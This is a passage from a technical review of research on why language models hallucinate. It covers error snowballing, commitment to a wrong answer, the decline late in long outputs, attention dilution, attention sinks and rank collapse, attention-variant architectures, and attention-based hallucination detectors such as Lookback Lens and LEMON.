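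Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut GPT-4's mistakes from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Snowballing still occurred, as 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference.

Both models are long out of date. Later reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they no longer have to produce a "Yes" or "No" in a single step, and they are more likely to retract a mistake. On two of the three test sets in *Self-Correction Bench*, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, began roughly three-quarters of its responses with "Wait".

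Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the models' reasoning, which starts over each turn, doesn't refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

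Reasoning models can still go wrong early within a single piece of working. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tried to predict wrong final answers from how uncertain the model was about its tokens, using progressively longer opening stretches of the working. In 14 combinations of model and test, from five model families, the prediction improved up to a point and then got worse as later tokens diluted the signal. The paper concludes that these models commit to a wrong path well before they finish. That is plausible, but a hard question could also make a model uncertain from the start without any particular step deciding the outcome.

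### When a wrong answer is settled

Two studies from 2026 looked more directly for the point at which a model becomes committed to a correct or a wrong answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Of these prompts, 27 split, meaning that each produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated continuations. For example, the model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw in 3 samples and with a wrong answer, such as Yangon, in the other 17. Prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", split most often (13 of 14). By contrast, 9 of the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories led to a hallucination every time.

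Akarlar then compared the model's next-token probabilities in the correct and the hallucinated runs. Because the prompt was the same, the probabilities were identical before the first token. Right after it, they differed clearly for 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination at the first token rather than drifting into it.

The design makes an early split likely, though. In the Myanmar prompt, the first token is already part of the answer. Any two groups of runs that start with different words will differ after the first token, even if the difference has nothing to do with truth. Comparing two groups of correct runs would show how much of the gap comes from ordinary variation in wording.

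To test whether a run's outcome can be changed, Akarlar used activation patching, which replaces one of the model's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from another run. Patches from a hallucinated run caused errors in up to 87.5% of correct runs, while patches from a correct run corrected at most 33.3% of hallucinated ones. Akarlar interprets this to mean that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty stopping.

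These percentages are the best results from 28 layers, with only 24 trials each. When Akarlar repeated the patch behind the 87.5% figure in later tests, it succeeded only 58% to 67% of the time. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without any patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so many of the runs might have gone wrong without the patch. A fair test of the asymmetry would restart the correct runs from the same point without a patch and count how many fail. Akarlar describes the layer results as exploratory.

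The experiment also found that some of the risk of hallucination exists before the model writes anything. A simple predictor using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt could estimate how often that prompt would lead to a hallucination, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was not statistically significant within each type of prompt, so the predictor mostly distinguished between riskier types, such as questions about a made-up treaty, and safer ones, such as questions about the currency of Japan.

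Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, asked whether the right answer was available when the model chose a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and the total was about 0.50 including some less probable tokens. But the most probable token was "Mos", with 0.31, so greedy decoding selected it and the answer was wrong.

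Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a total of at least 0.2. They gave 3,000 trivia questions to each of nine models post-trained to follow instructions. The large models made fewer mistakes overall, but the share of mistakes that were commitment failures rose with size in both families tested, from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 47% in a Llama model with 70 billion.

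Most of these cases don't establish that the model knew the answer, despite the paper's subtitle, which describes larger models as misfiring "despite knowing the answer". In about 80% of them, the model picked a token that fits the right answer but continued with a wrong one, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model could have produced "Adam Smith", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two names. An answer also counted as wrong if it contained none of the listed names, so this group may include some right answers in an unlisted form. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a first token that doesn't fit the right answer, made up only 6% of the wrong answers in the largest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama.

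In those clearer cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Post-training seems to make large models concentrate more probability on one token, whether it is right or wrong, which fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI saw in GPT-4.

Yeom and colleagues also show that the first token isn't special in itself. They asked a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to answer 500 questions in full sentences, so that it wrote several words before the answer. Their measure was near zero until the model reached the answer, and it helped to tell right answers from wrong ones only around that step.

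### Why the end of a long answer is worse

A long text contains many such decisions, and the later ones tend to be worse. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in summaries of up to 2,000 words. They broke each summary into single facts, used another model to score how well the document supported each fact, and averaged the scores over each fifth of the summary. For Llama 3.1 8B on the longest Wikipedia articles, the averages were, in order, 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Scores also dropped at the end of summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Vision-language models show a similar pattern in long image descriptions.

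One of the four models, Mistral 7B, mostly didn't follow the pattern, and for several document lengths the first fifth of its summaries was the worst. Human-written summaries of news articles got worse in the middle and then recovered. The decline is therefore not inherent in summarizing or in writing one token at a time, which Mistral also does.

Zhao and colleagues found a milder decline in GPT-4o's biographies, where the share of true facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word texts to 90.5% in 500-word ones. They largely ruled out the spread of errors as the cause, then ruled out the amount of preceding text, because a 200-word section on someone's career was about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it. Accuracy depended instead on how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate text, 400 on their career, 86.0%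 of the facts were true, compared with 88.3% when each text covered both topics in 200 words apiece. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its reliable facts first and then turns to doubtful ones.

That explanation fits factual hallucination better than contextual hallucination, because a model summarizing an 8,000-token document still has plenty of true material to use. Yang and colleagues looked at attention instead and found that in Llama, the last sentence of the summary got nearly four times as much attention weight as the first or middle one, while in Mistral the three got similar amounts. They suggest that Llama increasingly relies on its own text at the expense of the document, but a comparison of two models is only weak evidence for this.

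In one test, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 10 points below the average of the rest. Summarizing the document in pieces and merging the results reduced the gap to 2 points. A decoding method that gives the document more influence widened the gap to nearly 16 points, because it improved most of the summary but left the last fifth unchanged at 0.64.

### Hallucination basins

Akarlar calls the trap a "basin", a term from dynamical systems for a region that draws in whatever enters it, as a valley collects water. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) make a related proposal in *Hallucination Basins*, but they mainly follow a single token's vector from one layer to the next, while Akarlar follows a text from one token to the next.

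They take the average vector that a model produces for nearly meaningless prompts, such as "Hello", as the center of the basin at each layer. If a vector h comes within a distance r of the center μ, and each later layer shrinks the distance by at least a factor α below 1, then after k layers

‖h − μ‖ ≤ αᵏ r

With α = 0.8, for example, ten layers reduce the distance to about a tenth of its original value. The vector then contains hardly any information about the particular prompt, and the model produces a generic answer. The proof assumes that the layers shrink the distance, which Cherukuri and Varshney expect when attention is spread almost evenly. Their theory therefore links flat attention rows to hallucination.

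If the theory is right, the vectors of hallucinated and sound answers should lie in different places. Cherukuri and Varshney measured this separation with AUROC, using the distance to the center of each group. On one set of short factual questions, three of the four smallest models they tested scored about 0.98. On summaries, those four models scored only between 0.51 and 0.68. The theory predicts weaker separation for summaries, because a document has many good summaries, so the sound ones are spread out. But this means the theory is of little use for contextual hallucination in long texts.

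The results for short answers are not consistent either. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, scored only 0.57 on the same factual questions but 0.94 on questions about common misconceptions, where the theory predicts that the groups overlap. Some small models separated another set of questions perfectly as early as the first or third layer, which suggests a superficial difference in wording more than a trap that closes over many layers.

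Cherukuri and Varshney also moved the vectors of non-hallucinated answers towards the hallucination center, which raised the estimated probability of hallucination. The estimate came from a classifier trained to distinguish these answers from hallucinated ones, so it would rise even if no layer trapped anything.

### Commitment and drift

Early commitment and gradual drift contradict each other only if they are meant to explain the same decision. A model naming a capital city makes a single choice, which leaves little room for drift. In a long summary, each name, date and figure can have its own decisive step, and drift can mean that these steps become more likely to go wrong as the text goes on. The fortieth sentence may then be more likely to contain an error than the fourth, even if the error starts at a single token.

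The two accounts do conflict if commitment means that the opening of a long answer determines whether the rest is true. The errors planted in Zhao and colleagues' biographies are evidence against this reading, as are Yang and colleagues' summaries, which began well but declined late. Snowballing supports this reading, but only where the later text has to justify the opening.

Researchers could distinguish commitment from drift by stopping an answer at many points and sampling several continuations from each. The share of continuations that go wrong would jump suddenly under commitment and rise slowly under drift. The difference also affects how to measure attention. Averaging attention over a whole summary could reveal a slow shift away from the document but could easily miss one misdirected attention row at the token where the model wrote "Yangon".

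## How attention loses the relevant information

To copy a date from a document, a model needs at least one attention head that gives the date enough weight to influence the next token. A head can fail to do this if its attention row is flat, which spreads the weight too thinly, or sharply peaked on the wrong token.

### Dilution

The weights in an attention row sum to one, so every extra token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose a head attends to n tokens. The relevant one has a score of s + g, and all the others have a score of s. Softmax gives the relevant token the weight

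w = exp(s + g) / [exp(s + g) + (n − 1) exp(s)] = exp(g) / [exp(g) + n − 1]

so only the gap g and the number of tokens matter. This is also the largest weight any token can get in a row where no two scores differ by more than g, because raising any of the other scores would increase the total. With a gap of 5, exp(g) is about 148, and the weight falls from 0.60 among 100 tokens to 0.015 among 10,000:

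| Gap | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

A gap of 5 is realistic. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, a head can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight in a text of that length. But the gap varied widely between heads, reaching 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. With a gap of 14.8, a head could put over 70% of its weight on one token among a million.

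Veličković and colleagues prove that dilution must eventually affect every head in a softmax transformer. The list of possible tokens is finite, which keeps the model's internal vectors, and therefore the scores, within fixed limits however long the text is. Because this also limits the gap between scores, every weight must approach zero as n grows. The proof doesn't give the length at which this starts to matter in a real model. In a small experiment, they trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights became more and more even as they kept doubling the number of items.

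For softmax to keep half the weight on one of n tokens, that token's score must exceed the others' by ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth and studies α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Once the gap in scores is large enough for that to happen, adding more low-scoring tokens doesn't change the attention weights.

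In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution in a small model they had trained to find documents. The model reads a collection in which each document has a random four-digit code, then reads a query and writes the code of the document that answers it. It chose the right document for 95.8% of queries when the collection had about 45,000 tokens, but for 0.2% when it had 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one later layer, the right document's share of attention's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

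Individual heads still gave the right document their highest score more often than the model wrote that document's code, so some of the information was in the scores but was lost afterwards. Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. This can work because, with a multiplier of c ln n, exp(g) in the formula above becomes n raised to the power cg, which grows at least as fast as n when cg is at least 1. They also limited how many documents some layers could attend to. Together, the changes raised the success rate at a million tokens to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model built on the same base (20.2%). This is strong evidence that dilution caused much of the failure, though the model had trained on collections of only 256 documents and the test measured retrieval, not hallucination in ordinary text.

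Dilution doesn't always damage the output. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* that a head can learn to ignore the values of irrelevant tokens. The relevant token's small weight then makes the output small, but nothing else is mixed into it, and a later normalization step can restore its size. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, however, the size of the attention output barely changed as the right document's share collapsed, so material from the wrong documents had taken its place.

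Information can also fade from one layer to the next. A token's vector tends to grow as layers add to it, so an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller fraction of the input to later layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem because it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Dilution links errors to flat attention rows. Flatness is one kind of smoothness, so this goes against the idea that unsmooth attention leads to hallucination.

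### Attention glitches

Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments use a task that requires remembering a single bit. The text consists of the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore", each followed by a 0 or a 1. The digit after "read" must repeat the digit after the most recent "write". For example, the right answer after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" is 0. In principle, a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this task perfectly.

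The researchers trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". On new strings of the same kind, nearly all the models made no mistakes. The researchers then tried strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the last "write" can be hundreds of symbols back, and strings with only 10%, which contain many outdated writes. The transformers made occasional, unpredictable errors on both kinds, and the researchers call these errors attention glitches. The error rate varied considerably between models that differed only in their random starting values and training samples, and even between points in the same training run.

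An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had a twentieth of the training. It does not need to search the earlier text, because it can keep the bit in memory and leave it unchanged at every "ignore".

Liu and colleagues suggest dilution as one cause of the glitches and also show how a sharply focused head can fail. In their simplified one-head model, each token's vector includes a number that grows steadily with its position, so the score between two tokens contains a term proportional to the product of their positions. If this term is positive, the newest token outscores an old "write" once the text is long enough. If it is negative, an early "write" outscores a later one. The head works at every length only if training makes the term exactly zero. In a related experiment, early in a long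 string, a one-layer model attended to the right "write", but near the end it put almost all its weight on irrelevant recent symbols.

The researchers trained more than 10,000 transformers to find ways to reduce these errors. Training on a mixture that included the rare types of string worked best, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detectable errors. They also tried attention sharpening, which penalizes flat attention rows during training. This reduced errors about tenfold, but never reliably to zero. Some of the sharpened models put nearly all their attention weight on the wrong "write", such as the first one in the string.

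Attention weights alone also did not reliably predict whether a model would be right. Some unsharpened models gave the largest weight to an incorrect token and still answered correctly. In those models, the correct token made the largest contribution once each attention weight was multiplied by the size of the token's value vector.

To check whether ordinary language models have the same weakness, Liu and colleagues turned the task into a story in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Open models with up to 20 billion parameters often gave the light's state correctly, but all of them did worse as the story got longer. These models date from 2023 or earlier. The test also doesn't show that attention caused their errors.

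Liu and colleagues hypothesize that glitches inside language models cause some contextual hallucinations. Testing this would require finding the parts of a model that retrieve a particular fact and knowing what those parts should do, which is much harder in ordinary text than in strings of ones and zeros. They add that factual hallucinations may be unrelated to glitches. The strong effect of training data also makes it hard to estimate how common glitches are in current models, which learn from far more varied text.

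### Why attention sinks form

In real models, many attention rows are far from flat. Much of the weight often falls on the first token, even if it only marks the start of the text. A token that draws this much weight is called an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks in both small and large models, even when the input was random tokens. The sinks appear during pretraining, once a model has learned from enough data.

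Sinks seem to result from the same constraint as dilution, which is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head that specializes in, say, matching quotation marks has nothing useful to add at most positions. It can keep its contribution close to zero there by putting most of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. If 95% goes to such a token, the other tokens contribute only a twentieth of what they otherwise would. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls this a "no-op", meaning that the head in effect does nothing.

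The first token suits this purpose because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value is much smaller than the average of the others. Its key also points in a similar direction to most queries, which gives it a high score. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a function that computes each weight separately, so that the weights don't have to sum to one, no sinks appeared. This is good evidence that sinks form at least partly because the weights normally have to sum to one.

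Sinks may be useful. *Softpick* (2025) cites an argument by Barbero and colleagues that sinks stop attention heads from mixing too much information between tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers need sinks for certain tasks. *Softpick* proposes a substitute for softmax that needs no sink, but according to *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), this substitute comes close to softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones.

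An attention sink makes a head lose information only if the head would otherwise have attended to relevant text. If the head should be retrieving a date, for example, a sink that takes half of a row's attention weight leaves only the other half for the date and everything else. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that this does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because each useful token's share is already so small.

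Several research groups associate sinks with hallucination, and some decoding methods reduce the weight on them for this reason. But *KVSmooth* (2026) notes that earlier work doesn't explain why sinks would cause hallucination. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from the attention that sinks receive and found that it relied mainly on sinks with large values. Attending to a token with a large value changes the head's output, so the no-op account may not be enough to explain the association.

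### Subtracting or averaging out the noise

Some researchers use "attention noise" for the weight that goes to irrelevant tokens, whether it collects on a sink or spreads thinly over a long text. *Differential Transformer* (2024) tries to remove it by giving each head two sets of queries and keys, and therefore two attention matrices, and subtracting one from the other:

[softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)]V

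The model learns the number λ during training. Suppose the two attention rows for a token are (0.20, 0.50, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20), and λ is 0.5. Subtracting λ times the second row from the first gives (−0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05). The second token's weight was about three times that of each of the last two tokens, and is now nine times theirs. The first token had substantial weight in both rows, as a sink would, and ends up with a negative weight. The paper compares this with noise-canceling headphones, which remove a sound that two signals share.

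The subtraction seems to focus attention in at least one test. When the answer was at the end of a long context, a standard transformer gave 9% of its attention to the answer and 49% to irrelevant material, while the differential version gave 40% and 1%.

The paper also tested contextual hallucination, using a standard and a differential model with about 3 billion parameters each and the same training. GPT-4o compared each output with a reference answer and judged whether it was accurate and free of hallucinations. The table shows the share that passed, with 100 examples per dataset:

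| Dataset | Task | Standard | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarizing news | 44% | 53% |
| CNN/DM | Summarizing news | 32% | 41% |
| MultiNews | Summarizing several articles | 42% | 61% |
| Qasper | Questions about a research paper | 28% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | Questions about several documents | 36% | 46% |
| 2WikiMQA | Questions about several documents | 29% | 36% |

With only 100 examples, chance could explain most of these differences individually, but all six favor the differential model, and the average rose from 35% to 46%, which is unlikely to be luck. The cause is less certain. The differential model is also better at predicting text in general, roughly matching a standard model over one and a half times as large, so it would probably make fewer mistakes on these tasks anyway. The paper says only that the gain "possibly" comes from better focus on the essential information.

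Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) cast doubt on that explanation in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. They trained their own version of the model because the original wasn't publicly available. Its two attention matrices were similar overall but differed more on the most important tokens, so subtracting one from the other does cancel something they share. But the resulting attention wasn't generally sharper than standard attention. Except in the lowest layers, it had fewer weights near zero, and its entropy was often higher.

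Kong and colleagues instead credit three other effects: negative weights let a head count a token against something rather than just ignore it, heads duplicate each other less, and training runs more smoothly. They then added a learned subtraction to the outputs of existing models, without a second attention matrix. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this change and brief further training raised the average score on 11 language tests from 60.2 to 64.2, while ordinary further training on the same text raised it by at most 1.7 points. About 90% of the gain came from two of the tests, and none of the 11 was designed to measure hallucination.

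The subtraction doesn't prevent dilution either. *SEMA* (2025) points out that if every weight in both matrices shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, the difference between them does too.

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, instead treat noise as random fluctuation in the scores before softmax, and they reduce it by averaging. Each head computes up to eight sets of scores from shorter queries and keys, averages them, and applies softmax to the result. The researchers also think a model should attend less to sinks without ignoring them, since earlier work found that removing the first tokens from the KV cache harms performance. In their version of the Differential Transformer, 41% of the weights on the start-of-text token, a common sink, were negative.

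In models with 1.2 billion parameters, the average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge was 47.2% for standard attention, 47.6% for differential and 48.9% for integral. These tests don't measure contextual hallucination. It is also unclear whether averaging caused integral attention's higher score. The eight short dot products it averages add up to the dot product of one full-length query and key, so the formula as printed is the same as standard attention with the attention scores divided by √8 (about 2.8), apart from any difference in how the model encodes position. Training could undo that division by making the queries and keys larger.

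The entropy measurements are more useful for judging smoothness. In smaller models, Kobyzev and colleagues found that standard attention had the lowest entropy, differential attention the highest, and integral attention was in between at most layers. Standard attention also gave the most weight to punctuation and special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Since its rows often peaked on tokens with little meaning, flattening them could shift weight to words that matter. Sharpening helped in Liu and colleagues' one-bit task because that task required the weight to be on a single symbol. Low entropy alone doesn't show whether a row is concentrated on a relevant token, such as the right date, or on a comma.

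### Switching off whole layers

Li, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, tested the role of attention more crudely by setting the output of every head in one layer to zero. The feed-forward network in that layer kept working, but no information could move between tokens there. They tested eight to ten layers, one at a time, in each of four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and HaluEval, a larger hallucination benchmark. GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

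Disabling the third of the 32 layers in Llama 2 improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 percentage points. Disabling the 13th of 18 layers in the smaller Gemma model improved its accuracy on HaluEval by about 4 points. Disabling layers in the middle usually made the models much worse, and disabling a layer never improved Mistral 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that the layers near the beginning and end are the most likely to convey hallucinations, while the middle ones may contain factual knowledge.

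The gains are too small to support much of this. The test used 500 questions from HaluEval, so a 4-point gain means 20 more correct answers, and these were among the best results from many attempts. A layer that can be removed without harm may just be redundant. The losses from disabling middle layers are more convincing, but they don't show that those layers store facts. Ferrando and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests that some middle-layer heads may instead move facts about a name to the position where the model uses them.

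In one example, Llama 2 was asked which US state produces the most peaches and answered "The peach state is Georgia", but it correctly named California when the researchers disabled the eighth attention layer. Georgia's nickname is the kind of common association that Sun and colleagues describe. Attention in that layer evidently contributed to the error by supplying this misleading association, not by losing a fact from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the layer's attention rows were flat or peaked, because disabling the layer removes both kinds.

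### Rank collapse

Attention can also lose information by making the vectors of different tokens too similar. Each head's output is a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes differences, much faster when attention is flat. Suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers 0 and 1, and each layer replaces a token's number with its attention-weighted average. The causal mask keeps the first token at 0. If the second token divides its attention evenly, its number halves at every layer and is only about 0.001 after ten layers. If it puts 90% of the weight on itself, its number is still about 0.35 after ten layers.

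Researchers call the result rank collapse. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, so a matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors has rank 1 if they all point the same way. Dong and colleagues proved that a network made only of self-attention approaches this state "doubly exponentially" with depth. For example, differences between tokens might shrink from 0.1 to 0.001 in one layer and to a billionth in the next. Real transformers also add each layer's output to the existing vector and have feed-forward networks. Both counteract the collapse, so the proof doesn't mean that real transformers lose information this quickly.

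In a 2026 preprint, Cofone conjectures that rank collapse is a structural cause of hallucination. Cofone argues that the weight on irrelevant tokens accumulates as noise across heads and layers and speeds up the collapse. As a remedy, Cofone proposes that each token attend only to its neighbors and a few "landmark" tokens elsewhere in the text. The conjecture is untested. Cofone notes that it is consistent with models getting worse on long contexts, but dilution would have that effect even if the tokens' vectors stayed distinct.

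Some indirect evidence suggests that changing attention affects rank. Kobyzev and colleagues compared the effective rank of attention matrices near the top of their models on the same texts. In the last layer of the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the rank was higher with differential attention than with standard attention for 54% of texts, and higher with integral attention than with standard attention for 62%. If the type of attention made no difference, each figure would be about 50%. The comparison didn't cover the rank of the tokens' vectors or hallucination.

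The conjecture also conflicts with the idea that sinks cause hallucination. If Barbero and colleagues are right that sinks limit mixing, then sinks protect against rank collapse. Under Cofone's account, reducing the attention to sinks would then risk more hallucination, but the decoding methods that target sinks are meant to reduce it.

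## Detecting hallucination from where attention goes

When attention fails to bring the right information to the next token, the attention weights may contain signs of the failure. The model already computes these weights, so a detector can use them without sampling several answers or using a second model to check the result. But the detector needs access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models such as GPT-4 don't give to outsiders.

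### Attention to the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that contextual hallucination depends on how much a model attends to the source and how much to its own earlier text. At each step and for each head, they take the average weight on a token of the prompt, A(source), and the average weight on a token the model has already written, A(own). The lookback ratio is

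LR = A(source) / [A(source) + A(own)]

A head can give most of its weight to a long document and still have a low ratio. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 50, and a head puts 60% of its weight on the prompt, the average weight per token is 0.0006 for the prompt and 0.008 for the written text. The ratio is then only 0.07, whereas uniform attention would give 0.5. The formula also counts an attention sink at the start of the prompt as part of the source, although the sink contains nothing from the document.

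The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 heads, so each token it writes has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feed the averages to a logistic regression, a simple classifier. It multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the source supports the text.

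To train it, they had the model summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported stretches, and its judgments agreed with a human's 97% of the time on 70 of the summaries. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained an error. The researchers also trained a rival detector on the model's hidden states, which are the vectors passing between its layers. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the task it trained on and on the other task:

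| Detector | Text it scores | Same task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Marked stretches | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Hidden states (layer 28) | Marked stretches | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Lookback Lens | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states (layer 28) | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |

The first two rows are the easier test, because GPT-4o had already marked where each hallucination began and ended. A program that monitors a model as it writes has no such markings, so the windows are a more realistic test. With windows, Lookback Lens did worse than hidden states on the familiar task but better on the new one, though its score of 0.66 is still far from reliable.

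The signal was spread over many heads. A detector trained on questions scored 0.71 on summaries when it used only the ten heads with the largest coefficients, compared with 0.85 when it used all the heads. Some heads had negative coefficients, meaning that more attention to the source went with more hallucination. A detector that used only the 100 heads with the most negative coefficients still had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model's text consistent with itself and so need to attend to that text. This is a guess, since in a regression with a thousand overlapping features, a coefficient can be negative only because it offsets another head's. But the result counts against the simple rule that a model should always attend more to its source.

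### Choosing between continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer the model. The model draws eight continuations of eight tokens each, the program keeps the one that the detector rates most likely to be supported, and the process repeats until the text ends. The detector can't help choose a single token, because all the candidates for that token share the attention rows that the model computes before picking it.

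On 1,000 news articles, using Lookback Lens to choose among eight candidate continuations raised the share of sound summaries from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6%. On questions about documents, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, although the detector was trained only on summaries. With the hidden-state detectors, at most 48.9% of summaries were sound, so drawing eight candidates doesn't explain the gain by itself. A much larger checking model, trained on about 731,000 labeled examples, did about as well as Lookback Lens, at 59.0%.

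The method makes the model write about eight times as much text, and it can't help if all eight continuations are wrong. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and hallucinated far more than current models do.

### Moving a detector to another model

A detector trained on one model can't be applied directly to another. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,600 heads, and nothing indicates which of them correspond to the 1,024 in the smaller model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear formula that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. Using these estimates, the smaller model's detector had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on the larger model, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for detectors trained on the larger model. These scores are for marked stretches of text, and the two models belong to the same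 family.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which detectors were trained on five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families and tested on a sixth, with each model serving as the test case in turn. The text came from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from supplied material, with unsupported parts labelled. Lookback Lens had an average AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing. Matching up the attention heads first raised this to 0.571, but token probability alone did better, at 0.598.

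A head's number has no fixed meaning. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, does not change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number in two separately trained models to do the same job. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for one hallucinated token and found a correlation of 0.04 across all 1,024 positions.

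Their own detector, LEMON, is a neural network whose score does not depend on the order of the attention heads within each layer. It treats tokens as points in a graph, connected by attention weights, and also uses token probabilities. It averaged 0.694 on models it had not trained on, compared with 0.656 using only attention and 0.645 using only probabilities. Adding attention to probabilities therefore helped, but attention alone was only slightly more informative than probabilities alone.

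Bar-Shalom and colleagues then tested LEMON on ten more models answering questions from memory. It scored 0.677, against 0.538 for token probabilities, even though all of its training examples were about fidelity to a source. Some of the attention pattern that goes with contextual hallucination seems to occur with factual hallucination too. Monitoring the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LEMON slowed the model by only 6% to 8%.

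### Source and memory

A model can attend to a document without using what is in it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure a model's use of the source separately from its use of memory. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, and looked at cases where the documents were right but the answer departed from them.

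Their external context score measures how much the model uses the source. For each head, they average the last-layer vectors of the 10% of source tokens with the most attention weight, then calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the token being written. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong tokens or that the model attended to the right ones without using them.

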